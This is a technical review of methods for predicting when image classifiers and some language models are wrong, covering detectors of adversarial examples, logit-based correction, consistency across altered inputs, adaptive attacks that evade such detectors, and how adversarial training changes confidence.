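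DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a second network to judge whether a classifier was right, using either the classifier's final output or the output of one intermediate layer. Its judgments were 65% to 85% accurate over a wide range of tasks and classifiers. That range covers both kinds of input, so it doesn't show whether intermediate layers do better than final outputs. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each classifier was right, because marking every answer as right would be as accurate as the classifier itself.

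### Introspection-Net

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) applied the method to images altered by three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, the basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without a random start, and DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. On a handwritten-digit classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for benign images, 10.8 for BIM, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so they gave their second network the logits themselves.

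This network, Introspection-Net, has three dense layers of 128 units each, and every unit receives all the numbers from the layer before. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it for 60 passes through the data to return 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with the squared difference as the loss. The training data had 5,000 benign images and 700 from each of eight problem sets. These included three sets of attack images that the classifier got wrong, two of random noise, and two from unfamiliar image collections.

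The eighth set was called "errors". The digit classifier was right on 99.65% of test images, which left very few natural mistakes. Aigrain and Detyniecki therefore pasted 7-by-7-pixel black squares onto test images and kept those the classifier then got wrong. They did the same for CIFAR-10, where the classifier was a wide residual network, a common convolutional design. The tests used 2,000 images from each set and gave these AUROCs.

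| Wrong answers on | Digits: confidence | Digits: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a black square | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.676 | 0.698 |
| BIM attack | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| FGSM attack | 0.856 | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
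| Uniform noise | 0.212 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs or digits, whichever was unfamiliar | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.991 |

Introspection-Net's largest gain over confidence against an attack was on BIM with CIFAR-10. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers, confidence accepted 99.9% of the wrong answers and Introspection-Net accepted 7.3%. Introspection-Net did worse than confidence on DeepFool. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, where the average confidence was 0.54, so confidence already separated these answers well from correct ones. Introspection-Net could have computed confidence from the logits, but it had to fit one function to all eight sets, which probably made it less accurate on DeepFool.

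In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained one linear model on natural mistakes, corrupted images, unfamiliar images and attacks together. It failed on PGD images, where the network's confidence was close to 1. The network's average confidence on every other set of errors was between 0.25 and 0.93. A separate model for PGD worked almost perfectly, but choosing the right model requires knowing which attack to expect.

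Introspection-Net gained little on the images with black squares, and lack of exposure can't explain this, because the training data included 700 of them. More likely, attacks and noise push the logits into patterns that correct answers rarely produce, while the logits of an ordinary mistake look much like those of a correct answer. The black squares are only a stand-in for natural mistakes. On the natural mistakes of their CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen and colleagues found no gain, with an AUROC of 0.91 both for confidence and for second models trained on the output.

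The test couldn't measure whether Introspection-Net separates right from wrong answers among attacked images, because every attacked image was misclassified. Aigrain and Detyniecki compared these images with benign ones, so a pure attack detector would have achieved figures just as high. They also didn't train the same network on softmax probabilities, so the gain may come more from training on attacks than from the extra information in the logits. All three attacks were in the training data, and none was adaptive, meaning that each targeted only the classifier and didn't try to raise Introspection-Net's score.

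### Recovering the right answer from attacked logits

If an attack leaves a recognisable pattern in the logits, a second network might be able to undo the attack's effect. Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) tried this on ImageNet in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*. Their corrector maps the 1,000 logits to 1,000 new ones through a hidden layer of 10,000 units. They trained it on about 30% benign and 70% attacked outputs, with the true class as the target. The corrector can also serve as a correctness predictor, because a corrected answer that differs from the original suggests that the original was wrong.

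The attack was ten rounds of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The corrector restored most of the lost accuracy on three classifiers, but lowered accuracy on benign images by two to four points.

| Classifier | Benign, original | Benign, corrected | Attacked, original | Attacked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
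| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

In the last row, the corrected accuracy on attacked images is almost 14 points higher than the classifier's accuracy on the originals. The corrector never sees the image, so the extra information about the true class most likely comes from the attack. PGD uses the true label to choose its steps, which may leave a trace of that label in the logits. Li and colleagues compare this to *label leaking*, in which adversarially trained networks do better on attacked images than on benign ones. An attack that moved away from the network's own prediction would not reveal the true label of images the network already misclassified, so the recovery rates may overstate what the corrector could do against such an attack.

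Li and colleagues also found that, for PGD on ResNet-50, the corrector relied mostly on the logits of the same few classes, whatever the picture showed. The logit for "manhole cover" usually did the most to suppress the wrong classes. When they lowered the logits of the ten most influential classes by 20, correction failed almost every time. This shows how narrow the learned pattern is, but because they edited the logits directly, it doesn't prove that an attacker could do the same by changing pixels.

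*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a later method that attacks a suspicious image again to try to push it back to its original class. The method first needs a detector to identify adversarial images, because attacking a benign image creates a new adversarial input. The paper's detector wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of benign CIFAR-10 images, depending on how it was trained.

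### Attacks absent from training

Defenders can't train on every attack, so a trained predictor needs to work on new ones. Li and colleagues tested correctors on attacks not used in training, with 1,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack. MIM in their table is PGD with momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses numerical optimisation to look for a small change to the image. The figures give the accuracy after correction.

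| Corrector trained on | Facing PGD | Facing MIM | Facing DeepFool | Facing C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| C&W | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

Correctors transfer well between PGD and MIM, which are nearly the same attack. A corrector trained on PGD recovers about half of the DeepFool images, but one trained on DeepFool gives no protection against PGD. Attacks can even shift the logits in different directions. PGD usually raised the average logit in Li and colleagues' example, whereas all three attacks lowered it on Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit classifier. A rule learned from one combination of attack and network could therefore get the direction wrong on another.

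Gorbett and Blanchard tested a correctness predictor on kinds of error left out of its training. The predictor uses the sorted softmax probabilities and the activations of the last hidden layer. They trained it on three of four kinds of CIFAR-10 error and tested it on the fourth. Without FGSM images in training, its AUROC on them fell from 0.999 to 0.822, compared with 0.830 for plain confidence. Without natural mistakes in training, it scored 0.863 on them, compared with 0.930 for confidence. The predictor therefore lost its advantage over confidence on both kinds of error when they were left out of training. It did better on pictures of house numbers, where leaving them out lowered its AUROC only from 1.0 to 0.987.

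Detectors built on internal activations can fail much worse. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) reports tests, also on CIFAR-10, of detectors trained on FGSM. One of them, KDBU, measures how typical an image's internal features are. It scored 0.856 on C&W but 0.027 on PGD and 0.070 on AutoAttack, rating almost every PGD image as more normal than the benign images. The paper's own detector, which uses features computed from the logits, averaged 0.911 over the five attacks.

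The strongest recent result for transfer also uses internal layers. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) built a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. The detector combines three small trained scorers and a linear model, all reading CLIP's intermediate layers. They trained it on 8,000 pairs of benign and PGD-attacked ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 3/255. Across five attack settings at the same budget, including the full AutoAttack, it caught 99.48% to 100% of the successful attacks. It raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 benign images.

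Four of the five attacks are variants of PGD. Two are PGD runs of different lengths, and two are the improved versions used in AutoAttack. The fifth is the full AutoAttack, whose first method probably fooled CLIP on nearly every image, leaving few images for the later methods. All eight detectors in the comparison scored almost the same on the full sequence as on the first attack alone. The experiment therefore shows excellent transfer among variants of PGD, but it doesn't test smallest-change attacks like DeepFool.

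VoteAlign also detects only attacks, so it misses nearly all of CLIP's mistakes on benign images. Wan and Yang's attacks targeted only the classifier. Attacks that also target the detector can be far more successful. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked their own detector together with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector missed 57% of the successful PGD attacks and 96% of the successful C&W-style attacks.

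### What the restriction to outputs costs

By Chow's rule, the restriction to outputs would cost nothing if the network's probabilities were the true ones. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) states when training would produce such probabilities, for two classes. Suppose training finds the function f that minimises the expected cross-entropy loss among all possible functions. Then f(x) is the true probability of class 1 given the input x, and the label Y is independent of x once f(x) is known:

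P(Y = 1 | x, f(x)) = P(Y = 1 | f(x)) = f(x).

The activations inside the network could then add nothing. Real networks train on limited data and can represent only some functions, so they only approximate this ideal. The result also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and an attack violates that assumption.

Chen and colleagues attached a *probe* to each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each probe is a small linear model trained to predict the class from that layer's activations. A second model then used the outputs of all the probes to predict whether the classifier was right. They repeated the experiment after giving 30% of the training images a random wrong label, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The test labels were correct in both experiments.

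| Correctness predictor | AUROC, clean training labels | AUROC, 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on the output | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gradient boosting on the output | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on all layers | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gradient boosting on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, neither training on the output nor adding the internal layers helped. With wrong labels, training on the output raised the AUROC by up to 0.06, and adding the internal layers raised it by another 0.08. Some of the second gain may come from extra data, since the probes learned the classes from 10,000 images that the classifier had never seen. More information can also hurt: on the clean data, the logistic regression on all layers scored below plain confidence. Chen and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this.

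Gorbett and Blanchard's results on natural mistakes are similarly mixed. Adding the last hidden layer raised the AUROC from 0.930 to 0.939 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.860 to 0.847 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Internal activations helped much more with very confident errors. Among CIFAR-10 answers with confidence above 0.99999, confidence scored 0.513 and their model scored 0.922. The errors in this test included attacked, corrupted and unfamiliar images, but no PGD images. Confidence varies little among answers selected this way, which limits how well it can separate right answers from wrong ones, and the logits alone might also have scored above 0.513.

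A second model can also predict correctness from the input instead of the outputs. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained a second image classifier to predict from the picture whether the first would be right. They deliberately made the first classifier weak, with 64.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the 70% of images ranked highest, they report an accuracy of 90.87% when ranking by confidence, 91.51% by the second classifier and 92.54% by both combined. The last figure is impossible, because even if all the correct answers were in the top 70%, the accuracy there would be 64.08/70, or 91.54%. The figure for the second classifier alone would require an almost perfect ranking. Several other entries in the results exceed the same limit, so the paper is weak evidence that the method improves on confidence.

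Language models provide a clearer comparison. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* includes tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each answered with one of four letters. The second model was a random forest, another combination of decision trees. One version used only the answering model's probabilities and entropies, and another also used its hidden activations. A third used a different language model to read the question and answer, without access to the answering model. All three language models are small and old by current standards.

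| AUROC on MMLU | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.712 | 0.698 | 0.781 |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 0.693 | 0.791 |
| Trained on outputs | 0.776 | 0.698 | 0.793 |
| Trained on outputs and activations | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.830 |
| Trained on another model's reading | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.766 |

Training on outputs clearly helped for one model but hardly helped for the other two. Adding activations improved the scores for all three by 0.02 to 0.06. For LLaMA2-7B, Gemma-7B's reading was more informative than LLaMA2-7B's own activations. The same was true on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the scores were 0.925 and 0.897 respectively, probably because Gemma-7B could answer more of the questions.

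In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about images. They trained linear classifiers on the logits for the first word or word fragment of the reply. These classifiers could recognise unanswerable questions, and a further experiment used them to predict whether the answer to a maths problem would be correct. On the main tasks, classifiers trained on the logits outperformed those trained on the hidden activations at the same position.

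The number of outputs may explain the difference. A ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 reduces the 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer to ten logits, so it must lose most of the detail. LLaVA, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, produces 32,000 logits, enough to preserve everything in its much smaller hidden layer. Their tasks may also have been easy, because CLIP's representations of the image and the question gave strong results without any language model. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the datasets.

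## Comparing outputs across altered copies of an input

All the predictors so far use a single run of the network. Running it again on altered copies of the input gives more outputs to compare, still without looking inside the network. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after mirroring, a slight shift or added faint noise, so a reliable answer should stay the same. Disagreement between the outputs may be a sign of error.

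Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared the softmax probabilities for an image with those for a simplified copy that had fewer colour levels or smoother detail. Their score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2. The score works because simplification often undoes an attack. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.27% to 77.27%, but lowered its accuracy on benign images from 94.84% to 89.29%. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the detector was 99.74% accurate on an even mix of benign and attacked images. They then made attacked images that the network classified the same way before and after simplification, which kept the score below the detection threshold.

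### Flips, zooms and shifts

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) uses the same idea to look for both mistakes on ordinary inputs and adversarial attacks. Its basic method needs one extra run of the network.

1. Run the network on the image and record the probabilities p_1, …, p_K.
2. Mirror the image left to right, run the network again and record the new probabilities q_1, …, q_K. A slight zoom or shift can replace the mirroring.
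3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K), which is 0 when the two outputs are identical.
4. Reject the answer if D is above a threshold.

Suppose the network assigns the cat photograph probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for ship, and assigns its mirrored copy 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. D is then below 0.01. After a PGD attack, the network calls the image a dog with probability 0.9995. If it assigns the mirrored copy of the attacked image 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, D is about 0.94.

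Comparing a classifier's outputs on an image and its mirrored copy distinguished attacked images from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.966 on ImageNet. The attack, C&W, targeted only the classifier. The method works even on classifiers trained on mirrored images, because that training rewards the right answer on each version but doesn't require identical outputs.

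The gain over confidence was much smaller on natural mistakes. Bahat and colleagues also trained a small network on the highest logits of the original input and five altered copies, and this network did better.

| AUROC on natural mistakes | Confidence | Divergence score | Trained on logits of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

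The experiments did not include the same network trained on the original image's logits alone, so some of the gain in the last column may come from training rather than from the altered copies.

They also tested the detector against attackers who know how it works. The attack treats "rejected" as an extra class and searches for an image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class without triggering rejection. The threshold rejected 1% of benign images. The sizes are averages over 250 ImageNet images, in colour-value units.

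| Attack on the mirroring detector | Attacks that evade it | Size of change per pixel | Largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the detector | 2% | 0.75 | 12 |
| Attacker targets the detector | 100% | 1.64 | 18 |
| Attacker targets the detector, temperature 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51 |

With ordinary softmax probabilities, the detector stopped no informed attacker, and the changes to the images remained invisible. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.12 before softmax made evasion much harder and left visible marks on the images. Bahat and colleagues explain that a low temperature makes D depend on the few highest classes. Dividing by 0.12 also multiplies the logits by about eight, which may have made images that evade the detector harder to find without eliminating them. But attackers who would accept any wrong class still evaded the detector with changes that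 people could not easily see.

### How logits move under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, studied the direction in which noise moves the logits. They found that attacked images usually lie in a narrow region surrounded by images of the original class. Adding noise tends to move the logits back towards that class, though usually not far enough to restore the correct answer.

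Let y be the network's answer and k any other class. The *log-odds* of k against y are z_k − z_y, which is negative because y has the largest logit. The test measures how much they change, on average, when noise η is added to the image x:

g_k = average over η of [z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_k(x) − z_y(x)].

For example, suppose the attacked cat photograph has logits of 0 for cat, 8 for dog and −1 for ship, and that noise changes them to 3, 6 and −1 on average. The log-odds of cat against dog rise from −8 to −3, so g for cat is 5. The original photograph might have logits of 3, 2 and −1, which noise changes to 2.8, 2.1 and −0.9 on average. The log-odds of dog against cat then rise from −1 to −0.7, so g for dog is only 0.3.

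Some pairs of classes are naturally less stable than others. Roth and colleagues therefore adjust g for each pair by subtracting its average on benign training images and dividing by its standard deviation on those images. They flag the image if the result exceeds the pair's threshold for any class k, and they guess that the true class is the one with the largest excess.

On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255 and 0.2% of benign ones. Another model, trained on the g values, raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%. On five ImageNet networks, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the test flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of benign ones.

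These results are for detecting attacks. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 3.8% of benign images, so even if every false alarm had been on a misclassified image, the test would have caught only about one in 19 of those mistakes.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues drew 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Ten noise sources therefore require thousands of runs per image. The researchers report that using one well-chosen source and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster without a large drop in performance.

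### Attacks that imitate ordinary logits

Roth and colleagues tested their defence against an informed attack. At each step, PGD increased the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the input, so that the wrong answer would survive noise. The detection rate on the wide residual network fell to 71.4%, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%, and they concluded that the defence remained effective.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) first built a stronger version of the test by training a classifier on the logits of images and their noisy copies. This classifier detected attacks better than the original thresholds did. They then attacked both versions with *logit mimicry*, which gives an attacked image logits like those of a benign image. Even with thresholds that flagged 5% of benign images, the original test caught less than 2.2% of the attacked images and the classifier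 less than 1.6%. An attacker could also evade a detector trained on mimicry images by targeting it, and repeated rounds of attack and retraining did not produce a robust detector.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a very similar attack independently, and their analysis explains why the earlier attempt was too weak. They split g_k into two parts:

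g_k = average over η of [z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] + [z_y(x) − z_k(x)].

The first part is large when noise easily changes the answer, and the second is large when the network strongly favours its answer. Ordinary PGD makes the second part abnormally large. Smallest-change attacks keep the second part small but leave the image so close to the decision boundary that the first part is large. Averaging PGD over noisy copies reduces the first part but doesn't stop the search from increasing the second.

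The attack must therefore produce a wrong answer with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to bring the attacked image's logits as close as possible to those of a benign image from another class. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this always fooled the classifier. The test detected 17% of the attacked images with one noise source and 10% with ten. When PGD also averaged over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on benign images.

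Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a related detector that combines a noise test with a count of the attack steps needed to change the answer. On CIFAR-10, both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate fell to 0%. All these attacks were on ordinary networks. They expect logit matching to work poorly on robustly trained networks, because small changes to an image can't easily give it the logits of another class.

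### When disagreement adds to confidence

Kalita and Singh asked whether disagreement between copies contains information that the original output lacks. They made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. *Label stability* is the share of copies that keep the original answer, and *confidence deviation* is the average change in confidence. Their consistency score is

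½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation).

If the network gives its original answer on five of the six copies and its confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.9, or about 0.87. In every group of networks, the score was worse than confidence at detecting errors on benign images.

| AUROC on benign images | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
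| Convolutional networks with a retrained last layer, 48 runs | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, 36 runs | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, 42 runs | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen networks of mixed design, 39 runs | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

The score needs seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and the measured slowdown was between 7.9 and 15.2 times.

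Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. Let Δ_i be the change in the logit of class i between the original and a copy. For the answer to change, another logit must overtake the winning one, so the movements of those two logits must together cover the margin. This gives

logit margin ≤ √2 × √(Δ_1² + … + Δ_K²).

If the cat photograph's logits go from 3, 2 and −1 to 2.4, 2.6 and −1, the changes are −0.6, 0.6 and 0. The right-hand side is 1.2, which exceeds the margin of 1, as it must.

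Whether the answer changes on an altered copy therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how the logits move. Altered copies can add information only if the logits tend to move differently for right and wrong answers that had the same original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images with similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. Adding label stability to a model that already used confidence and margin raised its AUROC by 0.001.

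This seems to conflict with the small gains that Bahat and colleagues found on natural mistakes, but their divergence score beat confidence by at most 0.01 in the table above, and it did worse than confidence on classifiers fine-tuned with adversarial examples. A divergence score that Kalita and Singh tried on their CIFAR-10 networks, with their own six changes, did not beat confidence.

Averaging the copies' probabilities worked better than measuring their disagreement. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, confidence computed from the average over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. Averaging assumes that the network's typical output on altered copies is close to its output on the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on three collections of medical images, where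 averaging can make results worse.

The inequality also gives a check that takes little compute and needs no copies of the new image. Kalita and Singh computed the right-hand side for six altered copies of each of 1,000 unlabelled images, kept the largest value for each image, and set a threshold that about 95% of those values did not exceed. A new image passes if its margin is above the threshold. For an image from the same source, the chance that it passes and that any of the six changes would still alter the network's answer is at most 5%. The highest rate observed in 84 runs was 0.3%. The networks were right 98.9% of the time on images that passed, compared with 82.6% on the rest. In some settings few images passed, such as 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images on the convolutional networks. The guarantee doesn't cover attacked images, which come from a different source.

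Altered copies did help when noise had already corrupted the input. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. A score from the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, probably because blur removes some of the noise that caused the errors. Combining consistency with confidence required labelled examples of similar noise to work well, and a combination trained only on clean images gained just 0.009.

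### Disagreement under PGD

A PGD attack also corrupts the output by raising confidence in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would beat confidence in this case. They then tested the prediction on the same 14 CIFAR-10 networks and ten-round PGD attacks they had used for confidence, with three runs of 500 images per network. The attacks were generated without taking the consistency score into account. The figures are AUROCs for separating benign from attacked images.

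| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noisy copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency beat both confidence and the logit margin in all 42 runs at every budget. Confidence was easy to beat, because on average it did worse than guessing. The 42 runs also used only 14 trained networks, since the repeats changed the images and the noise but not the training. More usefully, consistency also detected errors in a mix of benign and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 at 2/255, compared with 0.32 for confidence.

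The noisy copy was almost useless at larger budgets, although Roth and colleagues had detected nearly all PGD images with noise. Their log-odds test directly measures changes in margin that the consistency score can miss. If noise reduces a margin from 20 to 12, the answer stays the same and confidence stays near 1, so the consistency score hardly changes.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that uses agreement between altered copies as a sign of reliability. It also applies a smoothing or frequency filter to every copy, because smoothing can remove more of the attack. Internal activations can also be more informative than the answers, as the last row of the table shows. *ATAC* (2025) reports a similar result for CLIP. Flips and rotations moved the internal representations of attacked images in consistent directions and those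 of benign images in scattered ones, and this difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of nearly 1.

### An attacker who seeks agreement

Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 rounds of PGD that also tried to make the copies agree. The attack maximises

L(x′) = CE(x′, y) − λ × average over the six copies of [CE(copy, ŷ) + |change in confidence|].

Here x′ is the attacked image, y its true class and ŷ the network's current answer to it. CE(x, c) is the cross-entropy loss on image x with c as the right class. The weight λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to agreement. With λ = 0, the attack is ordinary PGD.

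| Budget | λ | Attacks that succeed | Consistency, detecting attacks | Consistency, detecting errors | Confidence, detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

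The three consistency and confidence columns give AUROCs. With λ = 5, attack detection collapsed because attacked images became more stable than benign ones. But the attack then changed the answer in only 6% or 9% of cases, so most of the images that escaped detection were harmless. Error detection matters more here, and its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 throughout. At λ = 5, however, many of the remaining errors were probably mistakes that the networks had made before the attack.

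Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the copies in agreement, but rarely both. The objective may explain much of this trade-off. While the network's answer is still correct, ŷ equals y, so the second term favours images whose copies are also classified correctly. With λ = 5, that term can easily outweigh the one pushing the image towards a wrong answer, and the search may never leave the correct class. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that stable wrong answers are rare within the budget.

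Other evidence suggests that a better attack would find them. Informed attackers always evaded Bahat and colleagues' mirroring detector at the ordinary temperature, although they had to match only one copy and had no fixed budget. The log-odds test detected 71.4% of attacks when its designers tested it against informed attackers, but 0% after Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective. An attacker facing the consistency score could choose a wrong class in advance and push the image and all six copies towards it. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger objectives of this kind, and they do not claim adversarial robustness.

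## What the outputs of robustly trained networks reveal

PGD and logit mimicry both exploit the fact that a change of 8/255 per colour value can move an ordinary network's logits very far. Adversarial training restricts that movement. Attackers can still cause many errors on a robustly trained network, but they have less control over the accompanying logits. Confidence and the logit margin may therefore stay informative under attack.

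### Smaller logits and smaller margins

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained the same 18-layer network with and without adversarial training, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255 as the training attack, in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 94.5% of benign images correctly, but none under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network was right on 74.0% of benign images and 41.5% under the same attacks.

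Adversarial training lowered both the largest logit and the logit margin. Many of the robust network's margins were close to zero and few exceeded 5, while the ordinary network's margins were much higher on average.

The cross-entropy loss explains much of this difference. Take two classes and a group of training images that the network can't tell apart, so that it gives them all the same answer with the same logit margin m. If that answer is right for a share q of them, the average loss is

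q log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − q) log(1 + exp(m)),

which is lowest when m = log(q/(1 − q)). With q = 0.999, the best margin is 6.9. If attacks during training reduce q to 0.7, the best margin is only 0.85, because large margins make the frequent errors expensive. Late in adversarial training, the network in the study began to memorise its attacked training images, and its margins on those images grew almost as large as an ordinary network's. Its margins on test images stayed small.

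The adversarially trained network had smaller margins than the ordinary network, but its margins were better at predicting robustness. Its images with larger margins were much more likely to survive an attack, while no image survived on the ordinary network, whatever its margin. Seguin and colleagues also built a simplified mathematical model of the logits, which predicts that attacks change the logits most where the margin is large. This is compatible with the higher survival rate at large margins, because a large margin can shrink by more than a small one and still leave the answer unchanged.

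Robust training also changes which images get high confidence. The researchers ranked the test images of each class by confidence and compared the rankings across networks. The ranks of 11.8% of images differed by more than half the length of the list between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with only 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks tended to give high confidence to objects on plain backgrounds, while the ordinary ones gave it to a more varied set of images. Ranking by logits gave similar results, so adversarial training does more than rescale the output.

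The smaller logits of a robustly trained network also help make another network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained "student" networks to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained "teacher", using only benign images. A student reached 30.4% robust accuracy. When the researchers kept the teacher's largest logit for each image and shuffled the rest among the other classes, the student's robust accuracy fell to 13.3%. Keeping the top three preserved almost 80% of the original robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%.

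The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training images, and these mistakes were part of what the student learned from. When the researchers kept only the largest logit and, on the misclassified images, moved it to the true class, the student's robust accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The full set of logits therefore contains information about robustness that confidence and the margin omit. These experiments did not test whether a correctness predictor could use that information.

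### Right and wrong answers under attack

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of confidence in robust and ordinary networks. It paired each of 71 robustly trained networks from RobustBench with a network of the same design that had ordinary training and no extra data. It tested them on benign images, PGD images and images from Square Attack, the query-only method in AutoAttack, which the paper calls Squares.

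Robust networks were generally less confident than ordinary networks, whether their answers were right or wrong. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right. For six CIFAR-10 networks, the paper reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Network | Training | Benign | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
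| 18-layer residual | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| 18-layer residual | Robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| 18-layer residual, modified downsampling | Robust | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide residual | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide residual | Robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Wide residual, learned activation functions | Robust | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Downsampling shrinks the network's internal representation of the image, and activation functions are the simple non-linear functions between layers. Changing either seems to help, but the networks also differ in how they were trained, so the design may not account for all of the improvement.

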